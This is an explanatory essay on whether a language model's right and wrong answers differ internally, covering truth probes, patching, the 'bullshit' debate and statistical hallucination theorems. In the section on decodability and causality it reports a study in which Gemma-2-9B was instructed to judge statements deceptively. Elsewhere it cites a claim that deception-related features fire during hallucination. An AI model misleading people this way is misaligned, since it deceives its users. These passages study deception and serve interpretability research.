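# Do Correct and Incorrect Language Model Outputs Come from Different Internal Mechanisms?

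## How a language model produces an answer, and what "different mechanisms" could mean

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the program predicts the next word well across a vast body of writing. The finished program produces both true and false sentences, often with equal fluency. A plausible false statement presented as fact is called a hallucination.

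Some writers think the name misleads because a model produces true and false statements in the same way, and the statements differ only in whether they match the world. Some who hold this one-process view go further and call everything a model writes confabulation, a word that ordinarily means invented content that fills a gap in knowledge. Other researchers have found signals inside models that separate right answers from wrong ones, and they take these as evidence that something different happens in each case. Both sides could be right, because "the same way" can mean several things. Telling those meanings apart takes some knowledge of how a model works.

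### From prompt to next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. Consider one that receives the prompt "Barack Obama studied in the city of" and adds "Chicago". Given "Barack Obama was born in the city of", it adds "Chicago" again, and this time it is wrong, since the birthplace is Honolulu. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, use this pair and count the first completion as right. (Strictly, Obama took degrees in New York and in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and taught law in Chicago. Read "taught" for "studied" and the example works as intended.)

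The program first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. It swaps each token for a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model on which Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) concentrate in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The vector that a model holds for one token at one layer is a hidden state. Each layer changes it by adding two things:

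hidden state after the layer = hidden state before it + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention is the only part of the network that moves information between positions, as Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. Each layer has several attention heads. At each position, a head assigns weights to the tokens so far and adds in a weighted mixture of their hidden states. Any information about Obama that reaches the final "of" must therefore come through attention. The feed-forward block works on each position separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains a common picture of this block as a memory, in which it compares the incoming vector with a large set of stored patterns and adds an associated vector for each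 pattern that matches.

After the last layer the program turns the hidden state at the final position into a score *z* for every token on its list, and the scores into probabilities:

p(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*T* is the temperature, which the user or developer sets. Suppose that at *T* = 1 the birthplace prompt gives Chicago a probability of 0.6, Honolulu 0.3 and New York 0.1 (invented figures, with every other token left out). Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so the answer is always "Chicago". Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the answer is "Honolulu" three times in ten. Honolulu's probability falls to about 0.20 at *T* = 0.5 and rises to about 0.33 at *T* = 2, but temperature never changes the order of the candidates. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that temperature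 "does not change what the model knows". Once a token is chosen, the program appends it to the text and runs again for the next one.

No step in this process is defined in terms of truth. If someone samples the birthplace prompt twice and gets "Chicago" once and "Honolulu" once, the hidden states up to the draw were identical in both runs, and only the random number differed. After the draw, each answer becomes part of the input, so the two computations differ from then on.

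### Tools for looking inside

Researchers can study how a model gets from prompt to answer by examining its hidden states or by altering them. The standard tool for examining them is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from hidden states. For example, researchers might label a few thousand answers right or wrong and fit a vector *w* so that σ(*w*·*h*) is near 1 when the hidden state *h* comes from a right answer and near 0 when it comes from a wrong one. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. When the labels are "true" and "false", researchers call *w* a truth direction.

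The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three right answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong answers 0.6 and 0.2. Of the six pairs of a right and a wrong answer, it misranks only 0.4 against 0.6, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. An AUROC near 0 means that the probe ranks almost every pair backwards. Poulis and colleagues saw this when they trained probes at early layers on plain sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones. The probes had evidently picked up a surface feature that correlates with truth in one set and with falsehood in the other.

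In activation patching, the experimenter replaces a hidden state in one run with one from another run, lets the rest of the computation proceed, and measures how the output changes. For example, one could run the Obama birthplace prompt, swap in the hidden state that another person's name produced, and check whether "Chicago" becomes less likely. If it does, the replaced state mattered to the answer. The experimenter can also copy a state from an intact run into a corrupted one to see whether this restores the original answer.

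Geva and colleagues introduced attention knockout, which blocks the flow of information from chosen tokens to later ones. They set the relevant attention scores to minus infinity at a few neighbouring layers, so that at those layers the last position gets no information directly from, for example, "Barack Obama". They studied only prompts that the models completed correctly, so they could not compare right answers with wrong ones.

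A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers propose as the cause of a behaviour. In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) traced a circuit for recalling capital cities in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Two of its 144 attention heads, both in late layers, carry the country's name to the final position, and a feed-forward block then pushes the hidden state towards the name of the capital. A convincing circuit is necessary (the behaviour suffers without it) and sufficient (the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour). Few circuits meet that standard while staying small. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the behaviour. Ferrando and colleagues also mention cases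 in which other components compensate for one that an experimenter has disabled, so if disabling a component changes nothing, that is only weak evidence that it played no part in the behaviour.

### Decodable information and used information

A probe shows at most that information is decodable, meaning that a simple classifier can extract it from the hidden state. It does not show that the model uses the information to produce its answer, because the computation in later layers may not depend on it.

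The features a truth probe relies on can differ widely from those that affect the model's answer. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied an existing truth probe to Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which was instructed to judge factual statements deceptively. With a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits hidden states into thousands of candidate features, they listed the features closest to the probe's direction and, separately, the features to which the model's True/False answer was most sensitive. The two lists overlapped by about 12 percent. Removing features on both lists flipped the answer on 13 to 27 percent of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. On held-out statements, removing the shared features still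 flipped more answers than removing the probe-only features, but the difference shrank to 12 percent against 8.5 percent, so the earlier figures overstate it.

The correct information can also be clearly present in a model when it answers wrongly. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the last layer recovered the correct value with an accuracy of 0.739, 37 times the chance rate, on trials where the model had output a wrong candidate. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image models that count objects, found middle-layer states that changed the count when patched, even though probes could recover little from them. A failed probe therefore does not prove that the model lacks or ignores the information.

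### Four readings of "different mechanism"

Barez and colleagues define a "mechanism" as the organisation of a model's activations, and of the operations on them, that produces a particular behaviour. This definition does not tie each mechanism to its own set of weights, so the claim that right and wrong answers come from different mechanisms can mean at least four things.

The one-process view is correct if "different mechanisms" means *different procedures*, such as separate weights or a separate rule for choosing words when the answer is wrong. Every prompt goes through the same layers, and no step runs only when the model is producing a falsehood. Some recent models, called mixtures of experts, send different tokens through different feed-forward blocks, but a single learned rule chooses the blocks, and it contains no check on truth.

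"Different mechanisms" could mean *different components*, with other heads and feed-forward blocks causing the output when the answer is wrong. This is possible even though the weights are the same, because a component can be active on one prompt and idle on the next. For example, one of the two heads that Lv and colleagues found is active mainly on prompts about countries.

Correct and incorrect answers might come from the same components in *different states*. For example, a model may associate Obama strongly with Chicago but an obscure judge only weakly with the judge's home town. The same recall components run in both cases, but they retrieve little about the judge, so the output is close to a guess.

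The hidden states might hold an extra signal that tracks whether the answer is right, in addition to whatever produced the answer. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reviews earlier probing work that found hidden states contain information beyond what the next-token predictions show, which leaves room for such a signal. It could go unused, or later layers could use it to make the model hedge or refuse.

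The last three readings are open questions, and they lead one to expect different results.

| Reading | Probe trained on right and wrong answers | Patching and knockout | The two "Chicago" completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different components | Probably separates them, since different parts write to the hidden state | Disabling a given component damages right answers and spares wrong ones, or the reverse | Different heads or blocks bring about "Chicago" in each |
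| Different state | Separates strong recall from weak; fails on wrong answers that rest on strong recall | The same components matter for both, with larger or smaller effects | Look alike, because both rest on a strong association |
| Extra signal | Separates them even at equal strength of recall, and on new topics | Changing the signal may alter hedging or refusal and leave the answer itself alone | Differ along the direction of the signal |

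A high AUROC alone is consistent with every row of the table. To distinguish between the rows, an experimenter has to intervene on the model, or match the right and wrong answers for strength of recall before training the probe. A single pair of prompts is also not enough, because a classifier could tell the two Obama prompts apart just from the words "studied" and "born". A fair test needs many prompts in which each relation appears among both the right and the wrong answers.

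### True statements and correct answers

Experiments in this area measure two properties that are easy to confuse. If the model reads the finished sentence "Barack Obama was born in Honolulu", a probe at the full stop tests for statement truth, which is whether a text the model reads is true. If the model instead completes the prompt with "Chicago", a probe on the hidden states that produced that answer tests for answer correctness, which is whether the model's own answer is right. Poulis and colleagues explicitly distinguish the two and study only statements.

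A probe that separates true statements from false ones may not separate a model's correct answers from its incorrect ones. A finished sentence already contains the word "Honolulu", and recognising a correct pairing may be much easier than detecting, while writing "Chicago", that a better answer exists. Selection also matters, because a model's own wrong answers are by definition the falsehoods it rated most probable, while the false sentences in a curated test set may be ones it would never write. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) treats the step from statements to answers as something to test, and notes that truth directions still generalise poorly to realistic model-written responses. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) avoids this step by training its probes on the model's own free-form answers.

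### Kinds of error

Wrong answers come about in several ways, and a reading that fits one kind of error may not fit another.

A model can lack a fact, or it can hold the fact and fail to retrieve it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to distinguish these cases for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point, either by completing the passage or by answering a question. They counted it as known if the model mostly answered all four of a set of questions correctly without the passage. Two of the four asked for the fact in reverse, because a model may be able to say where the band Oasis played its first gig but not which band played its first gig at that club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, yet without intermediate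 reasoning they failed to recall 25 to 33 percent. The test for encoding is easier to pass, since it requires one success in two tasks, while a single failure in four questions rules out knowledge. This makes retrieval look worse than a more even comparison would. Still, reasoning before answering recovered 40 to 65 percent of the encoded facts that the models could not recall directly, which is hard to explain if the facts were missing.

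Intervention experiments support the same conclusion. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) sorted the errors of three smaller models by whether the model could answer the question reliably under a plain prompt. It then steered the models towards factual answers by changing their hidden states during the run. Steering removed up to 22 percent of the errors where the model had the knowledge and less than 8 percent where it did not.

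Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, classify errors without examining the model's internals. They ask the question again in up to 30 paraphrases, with varied instructions and decoding settings. If any version yields the right answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion. If none does, and the model never expresses doubt, they call it a confabulation, a much narrower use of the word than applying it to all model output. An answer that admits uncertainty counts as neither. The labels depend on how many versions are tried, since more paraphrases can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse. Because a single right answer is enough, a lucky guess can also pass for knowledge.

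"Born in Chicago" is an error of misleading association. The model has stored a link between Obama and Chicago that is strong and factual, but does not concern his birthplace. Because the error does not come from a lack of information about Obama, a detector that responds to weak recall is unlikely to flag it.

In faulty reasoning, the model has the facts it needs but gets a step wrong. *Failure by Interference* (2025) examines a small case, closing balanced parentheses, and attributes the errors to faulty mechanisms that overshadow sound ones. This result partly fits two of the readings of "different mechanisms", because particular components cause the errors, but the sound ones are also active and the outcome depends on which contribution is larger.

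Unlucky sampling can produce a wrong answer without any internal fault. *Control the Temperature* (2025) looked at mathematics problems that a model solved under greedy decoding and found steps where sampling a different number tended to ruin the solution. At these steps, the model often spread its probability over many tokens. In such errors, the hidden states before the draw are the same in the right and wrong runs, although they can show that the draw was risky.

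Lastly, a model can repeat a falsehood that was common in its training text. It may store the falsehood as it would a fact and retrieve it just as easily. Simhi and colleagues count memorised misinformation among the errors that a model makes with high certainty when it lacks the correct knowledge. Such an answer is wrong because the training text was wrong, so an experiment designed to detect faulty retrieval may find no fault.

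## The argument that every output is confabulation

A model can repeat a memorised falsehood without any internal fault, and the one-process view holds that the same is true of every error. Its best-known statement comes from Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI, who called language models "dream machines" in December 2023. According to The Decoder, he said a prompt starts a dream that is usually useful, and people call it a hallucination only when it is wrong. Even then, he said, it is "just the LLM doing what it always does". Karpathy meant this largely as praise, though he accepted that hallucination is a problem in a personal assistant.

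The linguist Emily Bender objects to the word "hallucination" because it implies perception, and a language model perceives nothing. *What are AI hallucinations?* (Furze, 2026) reports that Bender and her collaborators prefer "undesirable output", and that they think the difference between desirable and undesirable outputs exists only for readers. Furze agrees, and describes writing a true sentence and a false one as "the same act performed on the same probabilities".

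The fullest philosophical defence is *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), by Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater. They take the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that a liar misrepresents the facts, while a bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to. A Language Log post about the paper, also titled *ChatGPT is bullshit*, quotes Frankfurt's remark that bullshit "need not be false". According to Wyatt's *Output first*, a talk on the ensuing debate, the paper defines bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. It is hard bullshit if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, and soft otherwise.

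Hicks and colleagues argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit. If it has no intentions, it does not intend to convey truths. If it has intentions, they come from its design, and its designers built it to produce convincing, human-like text. Either way, it is indifferent to truth, even when its answers are correct.

Put together from these writers, the argument runs as follows:

1. Training rewards a model for likely text, whether or not the text is true.
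2. Truth is a relation between a text and the world, and the model works only on text.
3. The same computation produces the output whether it turns out true or false.
4. So nothing inside the model marks an output as true.

If that is right, one word should cover all of a model's output, and "confabulation" and "bullshit" are candidates.

### Likely text and true text

The claim about training is accurate for the first stage of training. If a training passage contains a falsehood, the model gets the same reward for predicting it as for predicting a fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) adds that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

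In later stages of training, human raters compare answers, and developers train the model towards the ones raters prefer, which are often the correct ones. Wyatt reports an objection by Gunkel and Coghlan (2025) that models fine-tuned for correctness appear to track truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it.

A deeper problem is that the argument infers what the trained model contains from what training rewards. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, regard this step as a philosophical mistake, because a system can track truth as a means to some other goal. Evolution, they note, selects for reproductive success, yet it produced humans who track the truth in at least some domains. Similarly, a model would predict the next line of a chemistry textbook better if it kept track of some chemistry. This does not prove that the model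 does so, but the fact that it was trained to predict text does not rule it out.

Hicks and colleagues concede that people write true sentences more often than chance would produce them, so a likely continuation has a better than random chance of being true. They reply that a model which tracks truth in this way does so only indirectly and incidentally. That may be enough to support their claim about intentions, but it has no bearing on whether right and wrong answers differ internally, because training could produce such a difference as a by-product.

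### Truth as a relation to the world

The premise about truth does mean no hidden state can guarantee that an answer is true, and no experiment could show otherwise. Suppose a model correctly names the tallest building in a city, and a taller one opens the next day. The same prompt still produces the same hidden states and, with greedy decoding, the same answer, which is now false.

The same limit applies to a printed encyclopaedia and to human memory, however, and it is compatible with a weaker connection, in which some internal states usually accompany true answers and others usually accompany false ones. A liquid thermometer, for example, gives right and wrong readings by the same physics, as the liquid expands and the column rises. If it hangs in direct sunlight, it might read 31 degrees when the air is at 24. The thermometer is working properly, so nobody could discover the error by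 inspecting it. If the column has split, the liquid still expands as before and the reading is wrong, but anyone who looks closely can see the gap.

A memorised falsehood resembles the reading of a thermometer left in the sun, which is wrong even though the thermometer works normally. If weak recall leaves some trace in the hidden states, a guess about an obscure person may resemble the reading of a thermometer with a split column, where the fault can be seen in the instrument itself. Experiments are needed to find out whether weak recall leaves such a trace, and the answer may vary with the kind of error.

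### One program, many states

The argument fails at the claim that the same computation produces both correct and incorrect outputs, because "the same computation" can mean the same program or the same internal states. The model runs the same program for every prompt, but its internal states have to vary, or it would give every question the same answer.

Furze's phrase about the same probabilities is true when someone samples the same prompt twice, because the model's states before the draw are identical. It is not true of two different questions, because a model might give nearly all its probability to one answer about Paris and spread it over dozens of answers about a village. Furze's own explanation of errors relies on such a difference. He writes that when the training data on a topic are thin, the model still produces a confident answer but has "nothing solid underneath it". If a well-documented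 answer does have something solid underneath it, the two answers differ inside the model even when they read alike.

The premises establish that a model can produce falsehoods through ordinary prediction, without a separate faulty module, and that readers cannot rely on a false answer to look different from a true one. But the internal processing behind true and false answers could still differ.

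One can accept that a model is always guessing and still expect its correct and incorrect outputs to differ internally. In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares the model to a pupil who writes "Thomas Edison" for every unknown inventor, because a wrong guess loses no marks and a right one gains one. (A commenter objects that training does penalize wrong guesses, and penalizes them more when the model gives less probability to the actual next word.) Alexander also says that researchers see features related to deception become active when a model hallucinates, and he concludes that the model knows its answer is unlikely to be right. If the observation holds generally, it contradicts the claim that nothing inside the model distinguishes correct outputs from incorrect ones. His conclusion about what the model knows is less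 certain, because researchers chose the label "deception", and the features might respond to fiction or doubt as well as to lying.

### Replies to the bullshit paper

Gunkel and Coghlan want to define bullshit by the qualities of the output, such as falsity, illogicality or pseudo-profundity, rather than by the process that produced it. Wyatt gives two of their reasons besides the point about fine-tuning. The first is that comparing a model with a human bullshitter anthropomorphises the model, because the human could care about truth but doesn't, while it is highly contentious whether a model could care about anything. The second is that the account of Hicks and colleagues is not selective, since it classes everything a model writes as bullshit.

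Wyatt illustrates the last point with two cases. In one, ChatGPT lists five recent articles on theories of truth, none of which exists. In the other, Claude reviews a draft paper and finds real flaws that its author had missed. Most people would call only the list bullshit, but Hicks and colleagues must call both outputs bullshit. They would presumably accept this, since they say that a chatbot is bullshitting even when it is right. Wyatt also grants that Gunkel and Coghlan's reasons are not decisive and that a more sophisticated process-based account might answer some of them.

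Wyatt proposes that an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. This definition fits the two cases well, but it cannot show how the model arrived at its answer. It counts a well-recalled but irrelevant fact as bullshit, but not a lucky guess that helps the user. Wyatt treats the causes of bad output, such as gaps in training data or features of the architecture, as a separate matter. Output-based accounts therefore describe what users receive better than the original account does, but they do not help resolve the dispute about mechanisms.

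The same talk includes an example from the philosopher Florian Cova (2024) that weakens the link between bullshit and indifference to truth. A waiter in Nice describes sardines in oil to a tourist as "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence". The name is plainly bullshit, but whoever wrote the menu chose it to match the contents, and an experienced diner could work out what the dish was. If Cova is right, a statement can be bullshit and still track the truth, so even a good case for applying the word to a model would not show that its answers fail to track the truth.

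Other replies concern the model's function or the effects of the word "bullshit". Routledge, in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, distinguishes several philosophical models of what a function is, which matters for the inference from "built to produce convincing text" to "indifferent to truth". He also argues that the rhetoric of bullshit is counterproductive in education, where it undermines efforts to reduce harm and obscures possible benefits. This would be a reason to choose another word even if the paper were right about the mechanism. A columnist in KMWorld's *On Chat AI and BS* accepts that language models and human bullshitters both have a problem with the truth, but denies that it is exactly the same problem.

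### Which word to use

If every output is called a hallucination, the word no longer distinguishes an invented court case from a real one. A lawyer who asks whether a citation is a hallucination wants to know if the case exists. The broad usage is not false, but it gives up a distinction that people need and that its defenders still draw. Karpathy spoke of improving the accuracy of assistants, and Furze uses "hallucination" for false output throughout his essay because, he says, everyone searches for that term.

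The alternative terms are too broad. "Undesirable output" doesn't imply perception, but it also covers a rude answer or one in the wrong language. *Just noise in the neurons* proposes "being wrong", which covers every error and so doesn't distinguish plausible inventions from other mistakes.

The journalist Benj Edwards preferred "confabulation" to "hallucination" because it suggests creative gap-filling without intent to deceive. Hicks and colleagues reject both terms. They object that "confabulation" implies that something exceptional happens when the model is wrong, and that the model fills a gap only on those occasions. They believe that it predicts the next token in exactly the same way when it is right. Other writers, who call all output confabulation, use the word without implying this difference.

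The clinical use of "confabulation" does not establish that correct and incorrect outputs come from the same process. An Astral Codex Ten reader, commenting on Alexander's post, quotes the memory researchers Asaf Gilboa and Morris Moscovitch, who describe confabulation as "honest lying", meaning that the patient says false things without knowing that they are false. The reader also cites two brain-imaging studies, from 2001 and 2004, in which neural responses differed between true and false recollections even when people endorsed both equally. The studies concern false recognition rather than clinical confabulation, and the comparison with language models is loose, but the results show that brain activity can differ between true and false memories even when the person is unaware of the error.

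### Evidence-backed and prior-only answers

*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) classifies answers by what supports them. An answer is evidence-backed if it rests on documents in the prompt, retrieved passages, explicit computation or citations, and prior-only if it comes from the model's learned distribution alone. Both kinds are necessary. On this account, an error occurs when the system presents a prior-only answer as if evidence supported it.

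An output can be true or false whether it is prior-only or evidence-backed. "Paris is the capital of France", answered from memory, is prior-only and true, while an accurate summary of a mistaken document is evidence-backed and false. A model can also misread the evidence it retrieves. Furze cites a Stanford study in which commercial legal research tools hallucinated between 17 and 33 percent of the time even though they were built on retrieval.

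Hintsanen's remedy is a gate outside the model that blocks poorly supported answers. It computes a support deficit from three scores between 0 and 1:

*S* = 1 − (*A* + *P* + *C*) / 3

*A* is the agreement among three sampled answers, *P* is how stable the answer is when the question is rephrased, and *C* is the share of its content words that appear in the supplied text. The gate blocks any answer with *S* above 0.55. Hintsanen tested it on 50 questions with three older OpenAI models. Ten of the questions came with two sources that contradicted each other, so the right response was to abstain. On these, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gave an unwarranted answer that passed the gate 70 percent of the time. They answered consistently from one source, with *A* at least 0.67, *P* at least 0.46 and *C* at least 0.26. Those minimum values give *S* ≈ 0.54, just under the threshold. Consistency and apparent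 grounding are therefore poor evidence of truth when a model consistently follows one of two conflicting sources.

A simpler condition in the same experiment bears more directly on the one-process view. Hintsanen told the models to abstain if the evidence was insufficient. GPT-4o-mini, which had given unwarranted answers to 38 percent of the questions, now abstained on all 40 questions that called for it and answered nine of the ten that the supplied text could settle. Its weights had not changed, and its behaviour could not have followed that difference so closely unless its internal states carried information about whether the text supported an answer. The test had only 50 constructed items, and the information concerns support in the prompt rather than truth. In a separate test with no supporting text, Hintsanen counted every answer as a hallucination, including any that happened to be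 true.

### What would refute the view

Herrmann and Levinstein offer a stricter test for when it makes sense to call an internal state a belief. They say the model must in effect tag a sentence as true or false, perhaps with some degree of confidence, and use the tag to work out what to write. A state can meet each of their four requirements to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* means that the tags are mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. Researchers can test this only on well-settled claims, and among those claims truth coincides with properties such as being easy to verify online, so tags that track one of these properties can appear to track truth. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann re-examined probes that seemed to read truth from hidden states. The original test sentences contained no negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not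 the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, about what guessing would achieve. Hicks and colleagues cite this work as a reason to doubt that ChatGPT has beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein conclude only that researchers had probed for the wrong thing, and they leave open whether a belief-like state exists.

*Coherence* means that the tags are consistent with each other. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same tag as "the dog is to the left of the cup", and a sentence and its negation should get opposite tags. Researchers can check this without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the model's confidence in "even" and in "odd" should add up to 1. Coherence alone is not enough to identify belief, because a state that tracked what most Westerners believe could also be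 coherent.

*Uniformity* means that one method of reading the tags works across subjects. A representation isn't uniform if a direction in the hidden states means "true" for cities and "false" for numbers. In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein saw weak evidence against uniformity because the truth directions for affirmative and negated sentences about cities seemed to differ.

*Use* means that the tag influences what the model writes. They imagine a model that advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain. An experimenter shifts its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead, the state was guiding its advice. The test is harder to interpret than a similar one for grammar, where changing a noun from singular to plural should change the verb. A model that aims to deceive also needs true beliefs, so the effect of altering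 a belief depends on what else drives the output.

Refuting each part of the one-process view takes a different amount of evidence. Researchers can refute the claim that right and wrong answers never differ internally by finding a state that separates them on new topics, after controlling for wording, even if later layers ignore that state. To refute the claim that models are indifferent to truth, meaning they never rely on any internal distinction between true and false, researchers must also show that the model uses the state. Only a claim that models have beliefs requires meeting all four standards. The claim that a single procedure produces every output is correct, and no result of this kind could refute it.

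A model's failure to meet the standards would not prove that every output is confabulation, either. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model might track truth in different ways for different subjects. Such a model would fail the uniformity standard, but its internal states could still differ between right and wrong answers.

Even a state that met all four standards would miss some errors, because a model that had learned a popular myth would mark it as true. A model may also correctly classify a sentence as true but not generate that sentence when asked a question, so researchers have to test whether the model uses the state when generating answers as well as when judging sentences.

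## Statistical theory and calibration

Judging whether a sentence is true and writing a true one are different but mathematically related tasks. Kalai and colleagues proved that if a language model is calibrated in a weak sense and its probabilities separate valid texts from errors poorly, it must also write errors. The theorem concerns base models, which have learned to predict text but have not had the post-training that turns them into assistants.

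### Generating and judging

The proof divides a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts *V* and errors *E*. Training texts follow a probability distribution *p* that assigns zero probability to errors. The model has its own distribution *p̂*, and its error rate, err, is the total probability *p̂* assigns to *E*.

In the judging task, half the items are valid texts drawn from *p* and half are errors drawn evenly from *E*. Any language model can act as the judge. It accepts a text if *p̂* gives that text a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors, and rejects it otherwise. Its misclassification rate is errᵢᵢᵥ, short for "is it valid". The theorem is:

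err ≥ 2 · errᵢᵢᵥ − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

|*V*| is the number of valid texts, usually tiny beside |*E*|. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to all the texts the judge accepts and the total that *p* gives to the same texts.

The judge can make two kinds of mistake, and each implies that the model generates errors. If the judge accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/|*E*| and will sometimes generate it. If the judge rejects valid texts, the model gives them too little probability. When δ is small, little of the missing probability goes to accepted texts, so most of it goes to errors. The factor of two appears because valid texts and errors each make up half the test.

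An invented world of 100 people illustrates the theorem. Every plausible text states that one of them was born on a certain day of the year, so there are 100 valid texts and 36,400 errors. People write about everyone equally often, but the training sample omits 20 of the 100. The model gives each birthday in the sample a probability of 0.01, and for each of the other 20 people it spreads 0.01 evenly over 365 dates. Each date then gets 1/36,500, just under the threshold of 1/36,400, so the judge rejects them all, including the 20 true ones. It misjudges 20 percent of the valid items and none of the errors, so errᵢᵢᵥ is 0.10. With δ at zero, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 0.20 − 0.003, or 19.7 percent. The model's actual error rate is 0.20 × 364/365, or 19.9 percent.

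The model could avoid these errors by writing "I don't know" 20 percent of the time. But the training text in this world never contains that phrase, so δ would rise to 0.20 and the guarantee would vanish. Miscalibration permits a lower error rate but does not ensure one. A model that wrote "1 January" for all 20 people would also have a δ of 0.20, and it would nearly always be wrong about them.

Pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text, tends to keep δ small. If the model gave too much or too little probability to the accepted texts as a group, rescaling that probability would improve its predictions. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the training loss under this rescaling, and the slope is zero at a minimum of the loss. Successful pretraining can therefore cause a base model to make errors.

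errᵢᵢᵥ can be high because facts are missing from the training text or because the model cannot represent a pattern that the text does contain. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. The theorem gives the same kind of lower bound in both cases, so we cannot identify the cause of an error from the bound alone.

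### Facts that appear once

The best-known consequence of the theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which can't be inferred from other facts. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. Sentences like this are common, so a model that predicts text well must give them some probability, but almost any that it makes up will be false.

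The error rate then depends on how much of the world the training text leaves out. A method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates this as the share of training examples whose fact occurs exactly once. When one example is removed at random, its fact disappears from the sample only if it occurred nowhere else, so this share approximates the chance that the next example will contain a new fact.

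Kalai and colleagues extended the result to questions and to answers of "I don't know". They call the share of one-off facts the singleton rate, sr. With *N* training examples, and with *m* as the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows, the following holds with a probability of at least 99 percent:

err ≥ sr − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Suppose that 20 percent of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday. A birthday question has 364 wrong answers, so 2/*m* is about 0.005. With 100 million training examples, the sampling term is 0.015, so a model with no miscalibration has an error floor of 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18 percent. With one million examples, the sampling term grows to 0.118 and the floor drops below 8 percent. The paper's summary says that a base model should err on at least 20 percent of birthdays, which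 is the limit for very large samples. The paper also describes a calibrated algorithm whose error rate in the same limit is no higher than the singleton rate, so the floor could not be much higher.

This argument concerns errors about people whose birthdays are missing from the training text. A model can memorise a birthday that appears once, and the argument uses such birthdays only to estimate how many others are missing.

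Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction in controlled simulations and found that hallucination rose roughly in line with the rate of one-off facts. They then deliberately miscalibrated the model by giving extra weight to about 6 percent of the training examples, which halved hallucination in some cases. Both results fit the theory. However, *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of the Kalai–Vempala bound becomes vacuous when the training set is too large relative to the number of unseen statements, unless one adds an assumption about how probability is spread over the unseen statements.

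The theory also leaves some well-known errors unexplained. Kalai and Vempala note that the title of a published article usually appears in many places, such as CVs and indexes, so there is no statistical need for a model to invent references. There is also no statistical need for arithmetic errors, since arithmetic follows rules. When models do invent references, there must be another cause, such as limited capacity. The theory also does not explain why frontier models fail to recall Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues found encoded in them.

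### What the proof assumes

The theorem assumes that the training text has no errors. The singleton bound also assumes that each fact has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, that there is only one way to write it, and that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training questions. Most of these assumptions make the model's task easier than it is in practice, so Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher.

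The proof assumes nothing about the model's internals. It uses *p̂* only as a list of texts and their probabilities, so the same bound would hold for any device that produced the same list, whether a transformer or a printed table with a random number generator. The theorem is therefore compatible with every reading of "different mechanisms".

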